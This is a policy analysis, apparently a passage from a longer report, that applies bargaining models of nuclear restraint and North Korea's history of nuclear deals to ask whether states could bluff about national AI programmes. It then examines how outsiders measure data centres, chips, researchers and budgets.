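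Benson and Wen conclude that a state can gain as much from extortion under inspection as under ambiguity. This comparison is about the chance of being paid, and a state may still prefer ambiguity if weapons would be especially useful to it in a war. They also consider whether doubt about a state's weapons can deter an attack, which is a separate reason for secrecy.

The 2012 result offers only limited reassurance to a payer worried about exaggeration. Inspection stops a state from being paid for weapons it does not have, but a normal state responds by building weapons it doesn't want, purely to sell them. The AI equivalent is a state that builds data centres only to trade them away.

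The 2012 paper also corrects its predecessor, which had found only one equilibrium with offers. In another, a normal state never builds, and the payer never attacks but sometimes makes an offer. This happens when the motivated type builds often enough to make an occasional offer worthwhile. Suppose that attack costs are 0.3 and 0.1 as before, each type is equally likely, weapons are worth 0.16 to a motivated state and cost 0.12 to build, and the payer's worry is 0.4. The motivated type then builds four times in five, and the payer offers 0.16 one time in four.

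That is the clearest case of a successful bluff in either paper. A normal state spends nothing, risks nothing and gets 0.04 on average, the same as it would earn under inspection by building weapons for 0.12 and selling them for 0.16. The payer's expected loss is 0.16 in both cases.

Benson and Wen cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as real-world support. Its members accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency spent $114 million on 890 such projects in 2010, while states outside the treaty seldom receive offers. The projects covered fields such as human health and agriculture, so the money looks more like a benefit of membership than payment for forgoing a weapons programme. The example shows that governments will reward states for accepting inspection, but it is little evidence of how they would price a particular threat.

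### Where these models fit AI badly

Both papers assume that a state which tries to build weapons succeeds, at a known cost. The payer is unsure about the state's motives and, without inspection, about whether it has tried. With frontier AI, much of the doubt is about whether the state could succeed at all. A government might spend billions on a training cluster and end up with a mediocre model. The payer would then learn less from observing the attempt than it does in the inspection model.

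In the model, a normal state also gains nothing from having weapons in peacetime, and its weapons worry nobody. But a capable AI system is useful for ordinary business, so even a government that is half-hearted about AI has some reason to keep one. And if the danger comes from accidents, theft or the system's own behaviour, a state with peaceful intentions can cause it too. Paying such a state to stop would therefore be less wasteful than it is in the model.

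In the model, the payer can attack and is sure to win. That is hardly realistic between the United States and China, and few other governments could consider attacking. Bluffing is risky in the 2010 equilibrium because the payer may attack, so a payer that cannot attack lacks that deterrent. It could cut off chips or cloud services, but only if the other state depends on it for them. The case where the payer sometimes pays and never attacks would hold without any military threat, so it is the more relevant of the two for AI.

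In the model, a state that accepts an offer disarms completely, and its disarmament is verified. In practice, a state can dismantle a data centre in front of inspectors but keep a copy of a trained AI model on a few storage drives, and its researchers will remember their methods. A payer should therefore value a promise of AI restraint at less than the full danger of the programme, which makes an offer worthwhile in fewer cases.

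Finally, each side in the model acts only once or twice, and there is only one state. Bas and Coe have modelled nuclear bargaining over time, where one state's programme advances partly by chance and the other state observes it imperfectly. If there is no deal, the observing state waits to attack until weapons seem close. A payer for AI restraint could also wait for better evidence, but not for long if a rival can build a frontier data centre in four months.

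Adding more states would bring back the copycat problem. In the numerical case where a motivated state's price is 0.2 and the payer's worry is 1, offers are worthwhile only if at least one claimant in five is motivated. If the prospect of payment drew in enough normal states to push the motivated share below one in five, the payer would stop making offers.

### Payment without deceit

In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) argues that a state can win concessions for a weapons programme it hasn't built without bluffing, because a real ability to build the weapons can be enough. He recalls in the acknowledgments of *Bargaining over the Bomb*, the book that contains this chapter, that he set out to prove that offering concessions in exchange for ending a nuclear programme could not work, but found mathematically that it could.

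In Spaniel's model, two states bargain repeatedly, and one of them can pay to acquire nuclear weapons, which would strengthen its position from then on. If its rival can credibly threaten preventive war, or if the weapons would cost more than they would bring in, the state does not build them and the rival offers no concessions. Otherwise, the rival offers concessions that reflect the value of the programme, and the state accepts at once.

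The state has no reason to take the concessions and then build, because it would pay for the weapons and lose the deal. The rival keeps making concessions because the state would start building if they stopped. Both gain from not spending on weapons, and the concessions divide that saving between them. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) adds that the cost of building has to be low enough that the state could afford to build but high enough that it would prefer not to. If building were very cheap, the state would gain so much bargaining power that its rival would no longer want to offer concessions and might attack.

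Spaniel's cases include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine after the Soviet collapse, Egypt at the time of the Camp David accords, and South Korea, Australia and Japan during the Cold War. If he reads them correctly, a payment to a state without weapons is not evidence that anyone was fooled.

Spaniel's result seems to contradict Benson and Wen's finding that a payer is never certain to make an offer unless it can inspect, but the two models differ in what the payer sees and when it acts. In Benson and Wen's original model, the state builds in secret before the payer decides, so an offer cannot persuade it to hold back. In the basic version of Spaniel's model, which leaves out secret programmes, the offer comes while the state can still choose not to build, and the payer would notice if it built. For AI, the question is whether a payer could detect a serious frontier project early enough to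 withdraw its payments.

Spaniel's argument also helps to define exaggeration in the ten-state example. A weak-programme state has something real to give up, and paying 2 for it is an ordinary purchase. Only the other 8, which the state gets by posing as strong, comes from exaggeration. A payer that treated every request for money as a bluff would refuse worthwhile deals with both weak and strong states.

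Frontier AI is very expensive, and most governments could not afford to compete even if nobody stopped them. In Spaniel's terms, building would cost these states more than they would gain, so a payer that knew this would offer them nothing. They would gain a great deal by persuading the payer that they were close to building. The United States and China are already at the frontier, so neither needs to invent a potential programme. The states most likely to benefit from a bluff are those in between, with money, electricity and some engineers but no settled plan.

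A payer that is unsure which states could really build faces the same choice as it did with eleven claimants. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford, Spaniel (2016) says that uncertainty about a state's ability or past activity can change the payer's best offer. The payer may do best with an offer that some states will reject, even though those states might then build.

The talk also describes how agreements can fail without any bluffing. A state that expects to lose its ability to build knows that the payments will stop when that happens, so it may build while it can. Export controls on chips could have this effect. A government that expects its chip supply to shrink each year would have reason to reject a promise of steady payments and start its training cluster now.

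Real potential also becomes less useful in bargaining when a state has too much of it. According to a Carnegie Endowment study (2018) of states that used nuclear technology to win concessions from the United States, the more a state threatens to build weapons, the harder it is to believe that it will hold back in return for concessions. Its position is strongest when it can first produce the material for a bomb, which the study calls a "Goldilocks zone", and each further technical step makes its promise of restraint less convincing.

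The same could happen with AI. Suppose a payer believes that a state has a strong programme but thinks there is a 40% chance that it will cheat, leaving the payer with nothing. The state's promise is then worth 9.6 to the payer instead of 16, so the payer will not pay the 10 that a state with a strong programme needs. A state that describes its programme as unstoppable and vital to its survival may therefore convince the payer that it would cheat, and so lose the deal.

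## What did North Korea sell, and how much of it was bluff?

In the early 1990s North Korea had a reactor that could produce material for nuclear weapons. Over the next twenty years it agreed several times to limit its nuclear programme in return for fuel, food and better relations with the United States. Inspectors, foreign visitors and the country's nuclear tests have since revealed much of what it had at each stage, so its actual capabilities can be compared with what the governments offering these benefits feared.

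### The 1994 freeze

The reactor at Yongbyon left plutonium in its spent fuel, and a plant on the same site could extract the plutonium for bombs, a step called reprocessing. In 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material. *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* (Wertz, 2018) recounts that inspectors then found discrepancies suggesting North Korea had secretly made enough plutonium for one or two weapons. North Korea refused them a special inspection, announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 removed fuel rods that it could reprocess. The Clinton administration was considering sanctions and military action when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and revived the talks.

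Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised to move towards normal relations. It also formed a consortium to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and build two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons. The reactors were to cost $4.6 billion. According to *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool* (Martin, 1999), South Korea agreed to pay 70% of that and Japan 20%, while the American share of the whole package was about 1%.

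Little of what North Korea sold was bluff. The CIA estimated that the two larger reactors, once finished, could have produced plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. In 1998 the IAEA was confident that all five facilities named in the agreement had stopped. Leon Sigal recounts in 38 North's *Bad History* that North Korea let its unfinished reactors decay beyond salvage.

But North Korea had agreed to give up only its future plutonium production. Until the reactor project was well advanced, it kept its spent fuel in the country and did not have to account for the plutonium it had produced in the past, which left open whether it already had a bomb.

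The payers were slow to deliver. Congress disliked the agreement and was reluctant to fund the oil, and Martin reports that the consortium's debts reached as much as $50 million by 1998. At the end of that year it still owed North Korea 109,000 tons of oil, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access*.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the press reported that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. If the suspicion was right, North Korea was being rewarded for freezing one programme while it built another.

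The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* explains why the site raised suspicion. Satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines, and the military crew that built Yongbyon was working there. The heaps of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, and the dams and pipes could have been part of a cooling system.

Others were less sure. A senior defence official told reporters that "for all we know it could be a big underground parking garage", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 18 August, 1998*. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, blamed deliberate leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to influence American policy. He pointed out that North Korea puts many kinds of facility underground.

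The most alarming figures came from a South Korean opposition politician, who claimed in October that the complex would start up in 2002 or 2003 and that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year (Federation of American Scientists, *Kumchangni*).

North Korea said at first that the tunnels were for storing food, and denied that they had any nuclear purpose. It asked for $300 million to let Americans look inside. The Independent's *Koreans refuse access to `reactor'* reported that this was compensation in case the suspicions proved unfounded, which implies that North Korea would have been paid only if it was innocent. A later demand had no such condition. In January 1999 the state news agency asked for $300 million in cash or "something" equivalent for a single visit, according to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 29 January 1999* (1999).

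Washington refused to pay a fee, but it badly needed to see the site because some members of Congress were threatening to stop the oil money. The two governments reached a deal on 16 March 1999. North Korea would admit an American team in May and allow further visits, and the United States would take "a step to improve political and economic relations". That step was a project to help North Korea grow potatoes (Arms Control Association, *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*).

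By then few people in Washington expected to find a reactor. The Los Angeles Times article *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S.* reported that officials and their Republican critics agreed North Korea was unlikely to have let inspectors in if there were anything to see. North Korea's denials had convinced nobody, since a guilty state would have denied it too, but its consent to a visit was evidence that it had nothing to hide there.

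Fourteen Americans went to North Korea on 18 May and spent two days underground after an initial tour. They measured and filmed the tunnels. Almost all of the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the official report reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The US government concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and badly designed for reprocessing, though North Korea could adapt it with substantial work. A second team found it unchanged a year later.

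Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that sceptics suspected North Korea had moved equipment out beforehand, because satellites had shown extra vehicles and people at the site. At the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) on 28 May, spokesman James Rubin replied that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would install such equipment. He also argued that the right to return each year would discourage North Korea from later using the tunnels for a weapons programme. NTI mentions a defector's claim that the tunnels vented fumes from a uranium mill under another mountain. The claim reached NTI through a Chinese debriefing and a Korean translation, and it concerns a mill, not the reactor Washington had feared.

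### Did the United States pay to look?

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that Washington had not agreed to compensate North Korea for access, and the State Department insisted that food aid was humanitarian. But GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), a study by Congress's auditors, cites a Congressional Research Service report that the deal provided at least 500,000 tons of new food aid in return for inspections. NTI says that North Korea accepted food instead of cash and received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. That value matches the original demand, but NTI takes its aid figures from a South Korean magazine.

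The United States gave North Korea 500,000 tons of food in 1998, before any deal on access, and 600,000 tons in 1999. Nobody knows whether the aid would have continued without a deal. If it would have continued at the 1998 level, access brought North Korea an extra 100,000 tons, worth about $50 million at NTI's prices. If Congress or the administration would otherwise have stopped the aid, the full 600,000 tons could count as payment for access.

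The food aid was probably connected to the inspection. During the talks, the Arms Control Association reported that American officials speaking on background linked food to access while the State Department denied it in public. Albright announced 400,000 tons of the aid on 17 May, the day before the inspectors' trip began. American officials also told GAO that the North Koreans saw the potato project as something they received in return for allowing the inspection.

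The potatoes were a poor reward. The American charities running the project estimated the first harvest at about 3,000 tons, when 8,400 to 12,600 had been possible, and most of the crop was in bad condition. North Korea had planted it late and in unsuitable places, and the weather was bad.

Other states could draw the same lesson whether or not Washington called the aid a payment. Benjamin Gilman, the Republican chairman of the House committee on foreign relations, supported the inspection but worried that governments would "begin charging the United States for ensuring their compliance with international agreements". Martin, writing in 1999, describes a fear that the 1994 deal would lead other countries to start weapons programmes, or seem to start them, as bargaining chips. He thought it was too early to say how common this might become.

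North Korea had not claimed a capability it lacked at Kumchang-ri. American analysts had inferred a nuclear plant from the dams and the soil, and North Korea charged for proving them wrong. A state can exploit similar doubt in Benson and Wen's model of hidden weapons, but North Korea was paid for removing it. A government with a large, well-guarded building and its own power supply could do the same to a payer that suspected a secret AI training cluster. It would not need to lie, and an honest denial might even help, because the payer would still want to check.

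The missile talks of the same period show that an opening price can be a poor guide to what a seller will accept. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which showed that the programme was real. In March 1999 it reportedly wanted $3 billion over three years to give up missile exports. The United States refused, and later that year North Korea agreed to suspend missile tests in return for a partial lifting of sanctions. A test pause is worth much less than an end to exports, so the two deals are not directly comparable. Still, a government that took $3 billion as the least North Korea would accept would have missed a smaller deal available within months.

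### The programme North Korea denied

North Korea's actual secret nuclear work was in uranium enrichment, which uses fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. By 1998, American intelligence agencies saw signs that North Korea was seeking the technology. Enrichment offered a way to make a weapon without the frozen reactor.

In October 2002 the Bush administration sent the diplomat James Kelly to Pyongyang to confront North Korea with the evidence. His counterpart reportedly acknowledged the programme and hinted that it was negotiable, though North Korea later denied the programme and the admission. According to 38 North, the North Koreans offered to give up enrichment and plutonium production in return for diplomatic recognition, legal guarantees against attack and no interference with their economic development. Kelly had strict instructions not to negotiate,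 and he ignored the offer.

After the United States stopped the oil shipments, North Korea declared the Agreed Framework void, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and began reprocessing the stored fuel, which held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The eight-year freeze had prevented North Korea from using that fuel in weapons, but the countries paying for it had never got the fuel removed from North Korea.

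Montgomery (2006), in the conference draft *Ticking Time Bomb or Fizzle*, argued that North Korea's enrichment programme had not gone far by 2002. He dated transfers of parts from Pakistan mostly to 1998 and noted that Pakistan's president had put the number of centrifuges supplied at "probably a dozen", whereas Iran had bought parts for 500. He also doubted that the programme had progressed much since, but was proved wrong in 2010, when North Korea showed American visitors what the visitors described as a "modern, small industrial-scale" enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

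An outside expert underestimated the enrichment programme, just as some intelligence analysts had overestimated Kumchang-ri. North Korea had encouraged the underestimate by denying that it was enriching uranium, because admitting it would have put the oil and the reactors at risk. A state has reason to exaggerate its programme while it is seeking a first payment, and to hide any continuing work once it is being paid to stop.

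### The Six-Party Talks and the first nuclear test

The next negotiations also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. In September 2005 North Korea agreed to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes in return for energy aid and steps towards normal relations. The agreement put off discussing light-water reactors until "an appropriate time". The same day, the American negotiator announced that the consortium set up to build the earlier pair of reactors would close.

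The 2005 deal stalled at once. The US Treasury had just accused a bank in Macau of helping North Korea launder money, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean funds there. North Korea refused to return to the talks without the money. It resumed long-range missile tests in July 2006 and set off its first nuclear device on 9 October.

The explosion was disappointing, and Montgomery calls it a fizzle, but it showed that North Korea could build a nuclear device. A country without plutonium could not have staged it. The enrichment plant North Korea opened to visitors in 2010 was similar evidence. To convince others of its capability, North Korea could show them something that a state with a weak programme would have struggled to produce.

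Three weeks after the test, President Bush allowed direct talks with North Korea. In February 2007 the North agreed to shut down Yongbyon in return for heavy fuel oil, and the United States arranged for the Macau money to go back. Inspectors returned and confirmed the shutdown. In October North Korea promised to disable the Yongbyon plants, so that restarting them would take longer, and to declare all its nuclear programmes. The United States promised to remove it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism and to end sanctions under an old wartime trade law.

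North Korea's June 2008 declaration reported 38 kilograms of plutonium, at the low end of American estimates, and left out uranium enrichment, work on the weapons themselves and nuclear help to other countries. By then Washington knew that North Korea had secretly helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. North Korea did blow up the cooling tower at Yongbyon. Bush ended the trade-law sanctions but restored many of them under a different law, so each side did its part but gave the other less than it expected.

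The talks broke down over how to verify the declaration. The United States wanted North Korea to accept a written inspection plan, although the October 2007 agreement contained nothing about verification at that stage. North Korea agreed orally to some measures, including samples from the declared sites, and the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in October 2008. North Korea then refused to accept the terms in writing, and Japan and South Korea pressed for a halt to energy aid. In 2009 North Korea launched a rocket, expelled the inspectors and tested a second nuclear device.

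The payers had bought a halt at Yongbyon in 1994 and again in 2007. Inspectors confirmed both times that the halt was real, but North Korea kept plutonium it had already made and the means to make more bomb material elsewhere. A payer that valued this partial sale as the end of the whole programme would have overpaid, even though everything North Korea offered was genuine.

### Food for a moratorium, 2012

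On 29 February 2012 the two governments announced a smaller bargain. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and nuclear activity at Yongbyon, including enrichment, and would readmit inspectors. The United States would send 240,000 tons of food.

Shortly afterwards North Korea announced it would launch a satellite, and claimed this was "fundamentally different" from launching a long-range missile. The rockets use much the same technology, and the United States and the UN Security Council rejected the distinction. North Korea went ahead in April, but the launch failed. Washington cancelled the food aid, having lost only time. North Korea carried out its third nuclear test in February 2013.

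North Korea had again offered something real, since it had already shown visitors the enrichment plant, but its promise to stop was doubtful. The two sides had issued separate statements instead of a single text, so the satellite question may have been a trap, a misunderstanding or a decision by Kim Jong Un, who had been in power for only a few months.

### Did North Korea ever mean to stop?

Observers who agree on these events disagree about why North Korea made the deals. Volpe (2017), in *The Unraveling of North Korea’s Proliferation Blackmail Strategy*, argues that it used the threat of building weapons to extract concessions, and that the threat worked best in the early 1990s. Plutonium production was just starting then, so the threat was believable, and North Korea could suspend the work without giving up much. Later it had a stock of plutonium and a tested device, and giving them up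 would have damaged the regime at home.

North Korea went past the "Goldilocks zone" described in the Carnegie study. In bargaining terms, its reservation price rose above what anyone would offer. Volpe adds that North Korea "may have liked to pretend" in later talks that it was still at the earlier stage. If so, it was exaggerating its willingness to stop.

The deals of 2007 fit Volpe's account less well. After its first nuclear test, North Korea won oil, the release of its frozen funds and removal from the US terrorism list, so its leverage had not disappeared. The test seems to have helped bring Bush back to negotiations. Volpe's argument better explains why North Korea would not trade away its arsenal than why other countries kept making concessions in return for pauses in its programme.

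Sigal rejects the idea of blackmail. In his view, North Korea wanted to end its hostile relationship with the United States so that it would not depend entirely on China, and it returned to weapons work when Washington broke its promises. In 1997 North Korea complained about late oil deliveries and slow progress in improving relations, and only then sought enrichment equipment. Montgomery similarly finds that North Korea mostly answered concessions with concessions and threats with threats.

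*The Domestic Politics of Implementation* (Aoki, 2018) supports part of this, finding that the United States retreated from its commitments partly because of politics at home. John Bolton, a senior official under Bush, later wrote that the enrichment evidence was "the hammer I had been looking for" to destroy the Agreed Framework. But Aoki does not claim that North Korea would have disarmed if Washington had kept its word.

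The dates of the enrichment programme matter for Sigal's argument. Montgomery puts the formal agreement with Pakistan in 1996 at the earliest, but he also cites a report that cooperation began in December 1993. If the earlier date is right, North Korea was looking for a second route to a bomb before the United States had made any promises it could break.

Others think North Korea's aim was always to have nuclear weapons. Wertz describes a school of analysts who believe that North Korea trusts only military strength, and that it made concessions to relieve pressure, collect benefits and gain time. The secret enrichment work and the incomplete declaration of 2008 fit this view. The freeze is harder to explain, because North Korea gave up two reactors that could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs each year, and left its spent fuel untouched for eight years. Perhaps it feared an attack,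 or could not afford to finish the reactors during a famine. Volpe, who also thinks the regime had long wanted nuclear weapons, suggests that the 1994 deal protected Yongbyon from an American strike while work continued elsewhere.

The evidence does not settle which reading is right, and North Korea's aims may have changed over the years. Sigal concedes that nobody will ever know whether it would have kept its word. On any of the readings, in none of these deals did it clearly collect a large payment for a capability it had invented. It had real plants and sold temporary halts at some of them. It also profited from doubts about the rest, only some of which it had created. If the third reading is correct, its main deception was to overstate how much it was prepared to give up.

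For a payer negotiating over AI, this danger is different from that of a weak state passing for a strong one and collecting 10 instead of 2. A government could let inspectors seal a real training cluster and describe it truthfully, then continue its work on rented computers abroad. The payer would need to base the price on what the agreement left out as well as what it covered.

North Korea is only one case, and an unusual one, so its record cannot show how often bluffing works. It was poor, isolated and well armed, and it eventually removed most doubts about its capability by testing bombs. A state that successfully sold an imaginary programme would instead take the money, dismantle very little and never test anything, and the payer might count the deal as a success.

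## How much of a national AI programme could be faked today?

A state faking an AI programme would have to fool people at research institutes, companies and governments who already photograph data centres from space, track chip sales and test new models. Most of them have no right to go inside the data centres, but they can still establish a good deal about what a country has built. They can establish much less about what it will build next.

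### Measuring data centres from outside

Large data centres are the most visible part of a programme. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the independent institute builds its public database of them. Its researchers start with news reports, company statements and permits, then search satellite images for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which seldom appear together at a warehouse or factory.

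A site's cooling units indicate its size, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. The researchers count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate the power available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha they saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

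Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it puts a site at 200 MW, the true figure is probably between about 143 and 280 MW. A government could therefore overstate the size of such a site by a quarter with little risk of being contradicted, but not by a factor of five. Epoch does sometimes make bigger mistakes. It once estimated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it had confused two kinds of cooling equipment.

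Satellite images show a data centre's cooling units but not its chips, so a state could in principle build a data centre and leave it empty. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking. An empty 200 MW site would therefore cost about $2.4 billion, compared with $7.6 billion for a working one. That is a lot to spend on a bluff, and thermal images or electricity records could still expose it.

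It is easier to claim capacity that nobody has seen. On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. It misses many sites below 100 MW, some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and many countries do not publish permits online. An honest state could answer doubts by disclosing its site's location, which a bluffer could not do, but it may have good reason to refuse because disclosure could expose the site to attack. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

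Even an accurately measured data centre may contribute little to the AI programme of the country where it stands, and researchers often cannot tell who uses it. For Stargate UAE, a large site under construction near Abu Dhabi, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. A payer that counted the whole site as Emirati capability would credit the UAE with an American company's work.

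### Announced and installed capacity

Stargate UAE is part of a planned 5 GW campus that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. Its first 200 MW was due to start up in 2026, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), on the Emirati president's website. By December 2025 the target was the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). In August 2026 an executive at the builder, Khazna, said that it had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and would hand over capacity that year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

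On 18 November Epoch AI still listed the running capacity as zero and expected 200 MW in December. The builders therefore seem to have missed the third-quarter date, though they could still meet the original one. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the latest high-resolution image on the page was a year old. Epoch based its December estimate partly on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, which was more than a year late. For recent progress, outsiders had to rely heavily on what the builders said.

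The phrase "first phase" has referred to three different capacities. Kamel used it for the initial 200 MW of Stargate UAE, and The National used it for the whole 1 GW. In June, officials put the first phase of the campus at 500 MW, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). These sources may simply have divided the project differently, but a payer that relied on the phrase alone could misjudge the capacity by a factor of five.

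The rest of the campus was still only planned in October. The government was also revising the plan because of the war with Iran, according to six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Electricity supply is another way to check the plan. The National calculated that the full campus would raise the country's current electricity consumption by a quarter, so the Emirates would have to build new supply. They are building a solar and battery project that will deliver 1 GW around the clock, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres. Together the projects cost about $7 billion, which makes them better evidence of serious intent than an announcement. They could supply only part of the 5 GW, though existing nuclear and gas plants might provide some of the rest.

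Saudi Arabia has also planned far more data centre capacity than it has built. In September, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Humain, the state-owned AI company, planned 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030. The following month, *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) gave the company's target for 2027 alone as 1.7 GW. The kingdom's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures in *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Arab News, 2026).

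Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW of computing equipment, about 5% of the 2027 target. The first 14 MW would arrive at the end of 2026, and Humain has set aside 50 MW of the later equipment for an unnamed American client. Humain has other suppliers and partners, so it could install more than this agreement covers.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) listed five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The largest running machine it named was JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips.

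| | Announced | Running |
|---|---|---|
| UAE campus | 5 GW, including 200 MW in 2026 | None listed by Epoch AI on 18 November 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.7 GW in 2027 (Humain) | 467 MW in early 2026 (all data centres) |
| European Union | At least 500,000 chips by 2027 (five gigafactories) | 24,000 chips in November 2025 (JUPITER only) |

None of these gaps shows that anyone set out to deceive. Most of the deadlines have not passed, and large projects take time. Big numbers also have uses unrelated to payment for restraint. EnterpriseAM reports that Humain wants to sign up customers before it builds, then use their contracts to attract investors.

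### Plans are cheap to declare

Developers everywhere propose more projects than they build. In the United States, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the grid, according to The National. That total covers projects of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many data-centre plans are speculative. But a developer that hasn't chosen a site has a reason to apply for several, and applying doesn't oblige it to build on any of them.

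SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* says that developers file permits for projects they never start and announce dates that slip by years. SynMax sells satellite monitoring, so it has an interest in making paper records look unreliable, but Epoch AI is cautious about them too. It includes a planned data centre only if construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion. Even then, work can stop, as it did when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

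Government paperwork may be even weaker evidence of a government's own plans. In the Emirates, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. A state in that position could issue a genuine grid connection approval for a data centre it did not intend to build.

### Chips

A payer can't reliably judge a site's compute from its power supply without knowing which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. Epoch AI expects 253,000 from the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which would give that site more than two and a half times as much compute per megawatt. A state that runs older or weaker chips can therefore look stronger by quoting its power capacity.

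Chip counts, chip speeds and national computing totals can all mislead without being false. Nvidia's data sheets often quote a speed that is double what most uses achieve, and a single GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so it can be counted as one chip or two. China aimed for 300 exaFLOPS of computing capacity by 2025, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). That target uses 32-bit arithmetic, while developers train most frontier models with faster 8-bit arithmetic, so it is not comparable with totals based on 8-bit speeds.

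Production figures can rule out the boldest claims. Estimates from Epoch AI imply that Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 is around half a percent of Nvidia's, accounting for both memory supply and performance. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Both are outside estimates, but a claim that Huawei had caught up could be true only if they were wildly wrong.

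Sales records leave out smuggled chips. A government has reason to keep quiet about them while export controls are the main concern, but if it wanted payment for restraint, it could hint at a large hidden stock, and no one could disprove this from sales records alone.

If the United States is the payer, it can more easily spot exaggeration by countries that depend on American chips, because it helps decide how many they get. Hancock reports that G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, but Saudi Arabia does not have the same export status. Washington would therefore have good reason to doubt a Saudi plan that needed far more chips than the United States was prepared to license.

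### Researchers and budgets

Published papers list their authors and where they work, so outsiders can count researchers and follow many of them from job to job. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, attributes 41% of top AI papers to China, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Papers are a better guide to a country's research community than to its frontier projects, because frontier developers have commercial and military reasons not to publish.

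A government can also count people who do not work for it. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, a count that would include a French researcher working in California. They propose that a multinational project try to recruit such people, and the figure is useful for that purpose. In a negotiation over restraint, a government could use the same figure to suggest that it could staff a frontier programme whenever it liked, though nobody knows how many of these researchers would come home.

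They also cite Meta as a warning against judging a programme by its hardware. The company had plenty of compute and data but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

Announced budgets often combine money already spent with promises, loans and hoped-for private investment. A payer can at least check whether the announced sum would cover what the state says it will build. Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 MW outright. If customers supplied the computing equipment, it would cover the buildings and power connections for about 208 MW. Borrowing could pay for much more, but the 1.7 GW target would cost around $65 billion, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

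Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps by 2029. An adviser quoted by Hancock points out that a listing would bring audited disclosure. The accounts would give a payer a more reliable record of past spending, though not of the government's spending plans.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It performed well below the latest frontier models on hacking tasks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

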